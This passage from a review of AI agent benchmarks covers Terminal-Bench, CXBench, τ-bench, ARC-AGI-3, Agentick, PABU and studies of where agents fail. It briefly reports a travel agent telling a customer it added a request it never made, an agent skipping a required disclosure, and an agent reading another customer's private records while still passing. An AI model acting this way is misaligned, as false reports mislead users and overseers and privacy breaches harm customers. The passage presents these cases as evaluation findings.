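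The environment should also stay the same from one month to the next. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of command-line work, needed repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Its designers had frozen the software images, but the tasks still used the internet, and outside dependencies changed in nine of them. Another eight didn't allow enough computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In other tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. The largest improvement after the repairs was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Every task has now been solved by at least one agent.

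A frozen environment makes scores comparable, but deployed agents must cope with changes to websites and software. Rabanser and colleagues recommend changing the environment deliberately, for example by renaming fields or making some tool calls fail. The tester then knows what changed and can give every agent the same changes.

### Scoring the final state or the whole run

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example that supports checking the final state. A travel agent tells a customer that it has added a quiet-room request, but the booking's request field is still empty. A grader that reads only the agent's final response might pass the agent, while a check of the booking would catch the failure.

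The final state can also look right when the agent has skipped a necessary step. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute for a bank customer. The bank requires written confirmation of disputes reported by phone, and US rules require it to tell the customer this and say where to send the confirmation. Only one agent does so, but the dispute records are identical.

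CXBench has 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. It gives each run two scores of 0 or 1:

r = (r_outcome, r_process)

The first score comes from a program that checks the final business records. For the second, fixed rules check things like the order of actions, and a language model judges what the agent told the customer. The state includes the interaction history, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model.

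Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on every task. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also passed every process check. On the banking tasks, these rates were 94.3% and 5.7%.

The order of the models changed too. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied at 77.5% on outcome, but 21.7% of GLM's runs passed both checks, compared with 13.3% of DeepSeek's. GPT-5.4 scored lower than DeepSeek on outcome, at 64.2%, but passed both checks more often, at 20.8%. Only six of the 21 comparisons between models were statistically significant, so much of the new order could be due to chance.

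The low process scores don't seem to come from an overly strict judge. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The published figures imply that the expert passed 27 runs and the judge 33, so the judge was slightly more lenient than the expert. However, the team had used these runs to develop the judge, and the reviewers were software engineers, so this doesn't show whether a regulator would agree. A run also fails if it fails any single item, however minor.

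Process scores also depend on which rules the designers include. Normally the CXBench software submits a form after the customer confirms it. When GPT-5.4 had to submit forms itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Yu and colleagues then rescored the same runs without checking how the agent submitted forms. The share rose to 18.3%, so the submission checks accounted for most of the drop.

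Final-state scoring also affects which mistakes seem important. Cuadron and colleagues compared airline runs with successful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing database change reduced the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup or other step that didn't change the database. This is partly because a lookup can't alter the database the grader checks. For the same reason, an agent that read another customer's private records could still pass.

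A sensible compromise is to score the final state in every task and add process checks only where the step itself matters. Customers care about consent, privacy and required disclosures, but few care whether the agent searched for flights before or after reading their profile. A grader that required the designer's preferred order for such steps would reject good alternatives.

### How many trials a score needs

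Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, reports 58.0% for GPT-5 on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with one attempt per task. The standard error is 7.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 72%. The official leaderboard gives 62.5% from four attempts per task, which is within that interval.

More attempts reduce only part of this uncertainty. If pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t, and a tester makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the average score is

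[ Var(pₜ) + mean of pₜ(1 − pₜ) ÷ K ] ÷ n

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from luck on each attempt. If GPT-5 had a 58% chance of solving each task, four attempts per task would halve the standard error to about 3.5 points. If it always solved 29 tasks and never solved the other 21, extra attempts would not reduce the error. Real agents fall in between, so a tester who wants to predict performance on new requests needs more tasks as well as more attempts.

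### Measures beyond average success

Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve measures in four groups and tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench's 26 airline tasks and GAIA, a test of general assistants, and ran each task five times.

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar actions and similar costs |
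| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the worst violation is |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for each task, averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the idle agent gets a perfect consistency score. On the 26-task leaderboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency, while one with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50. The measure usefully separates consistency from ability, but a customer would want to know both.

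The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the agent scores 0.9. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well but varied more in how well they handled rewording.

Predictability includes calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident in its successes than in its failures. An agent that always states 60% confidence and succeeds 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

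Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because a rare catastrophic action would barely affect the average. On τ-bench, recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

They conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. One of their reliability measures, predictability, isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although they describe their measures that way. They measure predictability with the Brier score, calculated here as one minus the average squared difference between confidence and result. An agent that states 50% confidence and succeeds half the time scores 0.75, while an equally well-calibrated agent with 95% accuracy scores about 0.95. Higher accuracy should therefore raise the reliability score even when calibration stays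 the same, which makes the small improvement more striking.

Faulty answer keys affect some of these measures more than others. The average calibration score is about 0.54 on the leaderboard for all 50 tasks and 0.68 on the leaderboard for the 26 tasks that were kept. An agent that solves a task correctly and with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Average outcome consistency is about 0.52 on both leaderboards, perhaps because an agent that repeats a correct answer can be marked wrong every time if the key is wrong.

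## Games whose rules and goals the agent must discover

A computer game avoids many of these grading problems because its program determines whether the player has won. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 such games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how efficiently people and AI systems learn new skills. In its two earlier benchmarks, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. The prompt contained all the evidence for the rule, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to produce the evidence by playing. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals".

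### What happens in an episode

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. At each turn the agent receives a frame, which is a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of frames if something moves. It then chooses one action. Each game allows some or all of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the agent acts. Winning a level leads to the next, and the public games have six to ten levels. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on a key opening a door or on green meaning "go".

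The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest contains only instructions for replying and a note that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

An agent that does nothing scores zero in these games, unlike in τ-bench's airline domain, and one that acts at random rarely does better. The designers aimed for levels that a random player wins at most once in 10,000 tries, although a random player wins the tutorial level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

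### What is hidden when the screen is visible

The technical report mentions "hidden state" but never describes the games as POMDPs, so the following mapping is an interpretation and not the designers' own account.

| Part of the POMDP | In ARC-AGI-3 | What the agent knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| State | The rules, the goal, the objects on the grid, and anything the game tracks off-screen | What the first frame shows |
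| Action | A key, an undo or a click | Which actions exist, but not what they do |
| Transition | Fixed by the game's program, with no randomness | Nothing |
| Observation | The next frame and the level number | The format |
| Reward | A score based on the number of actions | Only that it should win |

In the tiger problem, the agent doesn't know where the tiger is, but it knows how reliable its hearing is and the reward for opening each door. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent starts without knowing the rules or the goal. We can still model this as a POMDP by treating the rules and goal as a part of the state that never changes during the game. Each action then also tests the rules. Because the games aren't random, one well-chosen action can settle a question about the rules, whereas the agent in the tiger problem would have to listen several times to locate the tiger with confidence. But nobody could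 list all the possible rules, let alone give each a probability.

Past events can be hidden too. Suppose a door opens only after the player has touched two switches, which look the same before and after being touched. Two identical frames can then represent different states. The foundation's testing software accounts for this by identifying each state from both the frame and the hidden state.

Even if each frame showed everything about the current position, the agent would still need its history of frames and actions to learn the rules. To learn what a key does, for example, it has to compare the frames before and after pressing it.

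### Scoring by number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. (The report says that a level score can't exceed 115%, but the formula as printed allows 132%, because it squares the ratio after capping it.)

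A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

For example, suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels. An agent finishes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

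(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 27%.

A success rate would give 80% to any agent that finished four of five levels, even if it took thousands of random moves. This matters because an agent can make substantial progress in a game through search. In a 2025 trial competition, the winning entry scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the frame. The runner-up built a map of the frames it had seen.

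The score also penalises actions taken to gather information, as the tiger problem does. Suppose an agent with a poor idea of the rules would need 40 actions to finish one of these levels. If five experimental moves teach it enough to finish in another 20, its total falls to 25 and its level score rises from 25% to 64%. Only inputs to the game count as actions, so an agent should think before each move for as long as it is useful, although the compute costs money that the score doesn't include.

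The prompt doesn't explain the scoring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that models don't know how they are scored. An agent that explores thoroughly before trying to win will lose points even though it is following its instructions.

To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent on the official leaderboard once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore 4%, and the agent that needs 100 actions instead of 10 would in practice score zero.

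### How the foundation chose the human baseline

The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco, who had never seen it before and had one attempt. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold and doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them.

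ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baselines for late levels come from the more successful players, and the baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from two people. A score of 100% therefore means roughly that an agent completed every level as efficiently as the median person who completed it, which is well above average human performance.

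The foundation originally used the second-best player as the standard. It switched to the median after finding a level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, could rule out the shortest solution. On such a level, one person's lucky guess could set the standard for everyone. The switch and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by only about half a point.

Because the baseline comes from first attempts, it includes the moves people made while working out the rules. The foundation also estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. The difference between that estimate and the best first attempts shows roughly how many actions it takes to discover the rules.

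### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

These scores are from the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Standard |
| GPT-5.5 | Before July | 0.43% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | Standard |
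| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.5% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.7% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.1% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The harness in the last row comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the year's open competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. Some other models scored far lower, including Grok 4.7 with 10.1% in September and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 5.8% in October.

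Action efficiency no longer separates people from AI on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize had expected it to do so even after AI could finish the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with the Provider Adapter, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The scoring formula gives almost no credit for beating the baseline by such a margin, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

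### One model with two harnesses

Both of Astra's scores come from the foundation's own tests on the same games, but the harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one turn to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. According to OpenAI's account of the official harness in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 frames fit within that limit. People need about 50 actions on one level of the public game vc33, so an agent could lose the messages that record its first experiments before it finishes the level.

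The Provider Adapter uses features that a model's maker built for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses earlier parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
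| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each harness's best result, but the two results come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to 80 at "low". The adapter was cheaper at every setting. Across the public and semi-private runs that succeeded with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. Its best run still cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

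The obvious explanation is memory, since an agent that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again from its notes, which takes longer and makes mistakes more likely. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while using about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but the foundation's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

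Neither comparison shows how much each of the two changes contributed, because the published scores only cover runs with both or neither. The "none" row suggests that retained private reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since the adapter still added 61 points when reasoning was off and there should have been little to retain. With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with reasoning off than on the "low" setting. With reasoning off, the model may think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas on "low" it may think in private reasoning, which the harness discards. Testing each change separately would help show how much each contributes.

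### Which harness is fair

The foundation uses the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. The foundation also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its higher score in July, the foundation replied that its official results avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

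An identical interface may not test two models equally if one learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning and the other learned to write everything down. The Standard harness tests whether a model can discover the rules and whether it can decide what to write down, because its notes are all it keeps. Both are real skills, but the human testers could remember their earlier moves, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions that produced the human baseline. The foundation now reports results from both setups, which is better than choosing one.

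As in Luo and colleagues' formulation, the harness determines what the model observes, so a score measures the model and harness together. Many news reports ignored this and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did so. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large difference. Better models and better harnesses both contributed to the record.

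A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could therefore read the frames and play well when given the right strategy, but the strategy didn't transfer to bp35. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its two features are general and OpenAI also uses them in its own products.

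Other harnesses have the model write programs. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against every frame so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. The program is a guess at the game's transition function. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% for the same model with the official harness.

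That figure somewhat overstates the system's performance. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. The actions from the discarded run didn't count, although the metric is meant to count every action from first contact with the game. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from a 30% baseline to 100% inside the company's agent system, AVO.

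### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

Before scores rose sharply, ARC Prize studied why they were so low. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation collected 160 replays of the two models on the public games and wrote a correct strategy for each game. Coding agents then compared the models' reasoning with these strategies, and a person checked the findings.

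The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by the fourth step and the key that poured paint by the sixth, but it never combined the two actions into a plan.

Models also confused the games with ones they knew. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout and used its moves to test ideas that only made sense in Breakout. A familiar game is a reasonable first guess, but the model has to drop it when the evidence contradicts it.

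The third failure was to win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and Opus never recovered. The first win should not have reassured it, because by Bayes' rule a result favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. If the right theory and the wrong one both lead to a win on an easy level 90% of the time, winning leaves the odds between them unchanged. An agent would learn more from a click for which the two theories predict different frames, even if that click didn't help it win.

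Opus scored 2.04% on this game. The first of seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, so a perfect first level would have added only 3.6%. The 2.04% implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, since (28 ÷ 37)² × 1/28 is about 2%.

The two models tended to fail in opposite ways when updating their belief states. Opus became certain of a theory too early and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept returning to others and never became certain enough to act. In ar25, it identified the game's central mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

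These failures may not be fixed traits of the models. The foundation doesn't report how often each one occurred, and GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode because the ordinary tests didn't return its reasoning. The harness may also have caused some of the failures, since a model that loses its private reasoning after every move will probably keep reopening questions it had already settled. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because of this analysis and concluded that the harness caused much of the model's confusion.

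Astra's notes from the Standard harness are an example of better record-keeping, because a few lines take up far less room than the frames they replace. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it is facing. For other games it recorded which cell controlled which mechanism and listed the next moves in order.

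### Agentick and reference policies

Human testing is slow and expensive, and it yields a baseline only for the exact levels that people played. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, uses programs instead. Agentick has 37 kinds of task on a grid, such as finding keys for doors, pushing boxes, exploring in fog and herding sheep. Software generates new layouts at four levels of difficulty, and for every task there is a hand-built program, called an oracle, that plays it well. The score compares the agent's total reward with that of the oracle and that of a random player:

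score = (agent − random) ÷ (oracle − random)

A random player gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. An agent can score above 1, because some oracles aren't optimal.

The choice of oracle matters when part of the state is hidden. In the tiger problem, where random play averages −45, an agent that averages +4 scores 0.98 against the best policy (about +5.2) but only 0.89 against a program that can see the tiger (+10). If the oracle can see state that is hidden from the agent, even the best agent can't be expected to reach 1.

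Agentick's oracles also know the rules in advance, whereas the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 includes the moves people needed to discover them. An agent could therefore score low on Agentick because it spent time exploring, even if it explored sensibly. But the oracles work on any number of new layouts and can generate training examples.

Agentick is also designed to test language models and reinforcement-learning agents on the same tasks. It can present the same position as a text grid, a description in words, a picture or raw numbers, and every agent chooses from the same actions. Each agent in the main comparison played 3,700 episodes.

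| Agent | Preparation on these tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 250,000 example moves from the oracles | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 120,000 example moves from the oracles | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 0.309 |
| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 2 million steps for each task and difficulty | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 0.228 |

The fine-tuned model led on navigation, planning, reasoning and memory. GPT-5 mini led on generalization (0.437), which includes inferring a rule from demonstrations. PPO led on tasks with other characters (0.432), but it had the advantage of a separate policy for each of the 148 combinations of task and difficulty.

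The harness again made a large difference. Asking the untrained Qwen3.5-4B to reason briefly before each move raised its score from 0.023 to 0.228. After fine-tuning on the larger set, it scored almost the same with or without that step, so it had apparently learned from the examples to choose good moves directly. Text grids also worked better than descriptions in words, scoring 0.228 against 0.181.

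Both of Agentick's built-in harnesses give the model only the current observation, so the language models had no memory even on the tasks designed to test it. PPO, in contrast, received the last four frames.

Three commercial models, all cheaper than their makers' flagships, also failed every attempt at five of the hard reasoning tasks. Berseth takes this as a sign that prompting alone can't produce systematic search, but that goes too far, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on what the harness let it remember. Berseth had no budget to test the flagship models, so Agentick's results don't show how well the best current agents would do with a harness that preserves their memory.

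## Memory, and finding the step at which an agent fails

In ARC-AGI-3, the harness controlled how much of its own reasoning a model could remember. *PABU* (Progress-Aware Belief Update), from February 2026, trains the model itself to select what to remember. Instead of the full history, the agent keeps a short record of the stage it has reached and the few observations it predicts it will need later.

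### How PABU updates its record

In one example from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the agent has to clean a knife and put it on the dining table. It has just opened a cabinet and found only a sponge.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | Clean a knife and put it on the dining table |
| Current stage | Find the knife |
| Last observation | Cabinet 3 is open and contains a sponge |
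| Saved observations | None |
| Available actions | Go to the fridge, take the sponge, and many others |
| Actions tried at this stage | Go to drawer 1, open cabinet 1, open cabinet 2, open cabinet 3, and others |

The model then makes three predictions in a single call:

1. It decides whether to save the last observation. The sponge is no use here, so it saves nothing.
2. It decides whether the current stage is complete. The knife is still missing, so the stage remains "find the knife".
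3. It chooses the next action, which is to go to the dining table.

If the stage has not changed after the next observation, the software adds this action to the list of actions already tried. Once the agent finds the knife, a new stage begins.

The paper calls this record a belief state but acknowledges that it isn't a probability distribution over hidden states. Suppose the knife is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and the agent has searched three of them without finding it. A true belief state would give each of the other seven a probability of 1/7. PABU's record lists only the places tried, and the model has to infer from it where the knife might be.

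A true belief state also keeps everything in the history that could affect a later decision, whereas PABU can lose some of this information. If the agent is looking for the knife and sees a pan it will need later, it has to save that observation at once, or it will have to search for the pan again.

The training data came from 6,776 successful runs. For each run, the team used language models, simple rules or human annotators to label its stages, the observations worth keeping and the "critical" actions, meaning those the run needed to succeed. When a recorded action wasn't critical, they trained the model to take the next critical action instead. If the original agent opened three empty cabinets before it found the knife in a drawer, the model learns to go straight to the drawer.

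This uses hindsight, since nobody could have known at the time that the knife was in the drawer. Over many households, the model can still learn where knives usually are, and a wrong guess only wastes a few moves. The same rule would be disastrous in the tiger problem. A run that listens twice and then opens the safe door would still succeed without the listening, so training would replace "listen" with "open the safe door", and the model would learn to open a door at random.

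### What the shorter record contributes

With Llama-3.1 8B, PABU completed an average of 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier system. The 23.9% improvement reported in the paper is relative. PABU also averaged 9.5 rounds per run, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, which is used here because ATLAS has no published figure for rounds.

The plain average of PABU's eight scores is 69.7%, compared with 62.2% for ATLAS, so the 81.0% must give some environments more weight than others. PABU gained most in a simulated science laboratory, where it scored 85.5% and ATLAS scored 42.0%. It did worse than ATLAS on questions about the weather and about films.

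An experiment on ALFWorld with a smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, separates the effect of the record from that of the training targets:

| What the model sees | Actions it learns to take | Success | Average steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All recorded actions | 48.5% | 14.5 | 1.67 million |
| Full history | Critical actions only | 80.5% | 11.9 | 1.39 million |
| Full history | Next critical action at every step | 84.5% | 8.2 | 1.02 million |
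| PABU's record | Next critical action at every step | 90.0% | 8.1 | 0.50 million |

Most of the improvement comes from the training targets, which add 36 points even with the full history. The shorter record adds only 5.5 points, but it halves the input.

What an agent needs to remember depends on the task. In Wordle, the small model solved 40% of the puzzles with the full PABU record, 4% without the feedback on its past guesses, and none without the guesses themselves. In ALFWorld, removing past observations made almost no difference (88.0% against 89.5%), while removing past actions cut success to 75.0%.

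### Missing a fact or choosing badly

An agent can also have every relevant fact and still choose badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of failure in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They mainly studied "System One" models, which choose from a list of actions in one pass without writing any reasoning, so there is no explanation to read when they make a mistake.

Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 65,228 frozen records, including 19,663 test states. It has two kinds of question: one is about the next action, and the other is about facts, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is carrying. The model answers each question separately, so one answer can't help it with another. The states come from simulated households and games, customer service, web browsing and programming. The team tested 17 fast systems and GPT-6.1, a reasoning model.

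| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the model had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly fail by choosing the wrong action after reading the state correctly.

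Misreading the state still matters, though it happens rarely. GPT-6.1's error rate was 10.5% when it had all the facts right and 29.9% when it had at least one wrong. It had all the facts right in 94.3% of states, so if misreading had no effect on its choices, about 94% of its errors would occur in those states, rather than the actual 85%.

Some of the actions marked wrong were also fine. The team replayed GPT-6.1's errors in the simulators. Where the model had read every fact correctly, its action was as good as the one marked correct in 34% of cases in ALFWorld and 96% in TextWorld, a text game about cooking.

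The larger difficulty is that a model may answer every question correctly and still lack a fact that nobody asked about. To test for this, Li and colleagues group states that have the same correct answers to the factual questions. If no single action is right for every state in a group, those answers aren't enough to choose the right action.

They then generated 1,200 states where the facts do determine the action. Given four rules in order, the model had to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV, a commercial System One model, chose correctly every time when it saw only the facts, but 79.1% of the time when it had to find them in a record of earlier steps. Yet it answered questions about those facts almost perfectly from the same record. In about half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. When the team added JEV's factual answers to the prompt, its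 score rose to 96.8%. A short program that applied the rules to those answers scored 99.6%.

GPT-6.1, by contrast, had usually misread at least one relevant fact when it made an error. It scored 92.8% from the record and 100% from the facts alone, and it had read all four relevant facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. Adding its own answers didn't help because they repeated its misreadings.

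Even correct answers to the factual questions added only 3 to 7 points for most of the fast systems on the ordinary benchmark states. In 644 ALFWorld states, telling JEV the next sub-goal, such as "fetch the knife", added 16.3 points, while giving it a list of relevant facts added 5.3. But asking a model to name the sub-goal can be a misleading test, because GPT-6.1 named the expected one only 35.2% of the time yet chose a correct action 95.3% of the time.

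### Values inside the model

*Represented but Not Used*, from November 2026, looks for the same gap inside the model. Three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, navigated a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells, and shopped on a simulated website.

The team trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from the model's internal activations. In the grid, it predicted how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, given the map so far. In 34% to 58% of the grid states tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states. On the shopping site, where the probe compared pairs of products, it was right and the model wrong in about 40% to 44% of cases.

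A successful probe doesn't prove that the model had computed the best move, because the probe is trained on correct answers and might combine information that the model never combines. The probe did choose correctly when the agent had to detour around a wall, so it wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

The team therefore changed the activations to see whether the model's choices changed. Pushing them in the probe's direction had little consistent effect. A second method, which used learned differences between the typical activations for better and worse options, was more effective. It raised success on 100 grid maps from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and from 59% to 68% for the largest. Some of the gain may come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known walls with valid ones. The results suggest that, in these older models at least, useful information was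 present but did not control the choice. The method also requires access to a model's internals, whereas a tester can put Li and colleagues' questions to any model.

### Counting wasted moves

A tester can also look for failures using only the agent's actions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built grid maps with hidden tasks, some of which have prerequisites. The agent learns what is in a cell only by entering it. The tasks have random names, so the agent can't guess their order from general knowledge.

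At each step, the software works out which destinations could be useful:

| Situation | Useful destinations | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, and no reachable cells are unvisited | Those tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, and some reachable cells are unvisited | Either | Both |

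A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two destinations, because every step takes it closer to one of them.

Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which covers the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task. The score rises when the agent closes a loop, and whenever it visits a cell or uses a link between two cells more than twice. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises the score is an error.

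In one of the paper's example paths, the agent moves along three cells it has already visited. Suppose there is an unvisited cell beyond each end of these three, and no task is ready.

| Move | Cell | What the agent repeats too often | Stale score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | Nothing | 0 | |
| 1 | Middle | Nothing | 0 | No |
| 2 | Right | Nothing | 0 | No |
| 3 | Middle | Nothing | 0 | No |
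| 4 | Left | Nothing | 0 | No |
| 5 | Middle | Third visit to the middle, third use of the left link | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Right | Third use of the right link | 3 | Yes |

Only moves 5 and 6 count as exploration errors, although all six moves were wasteful because the agent could have entered a new cell at the start. The measure allows some backtracking because it is meant to count only moves that no reasonable strategy would include.

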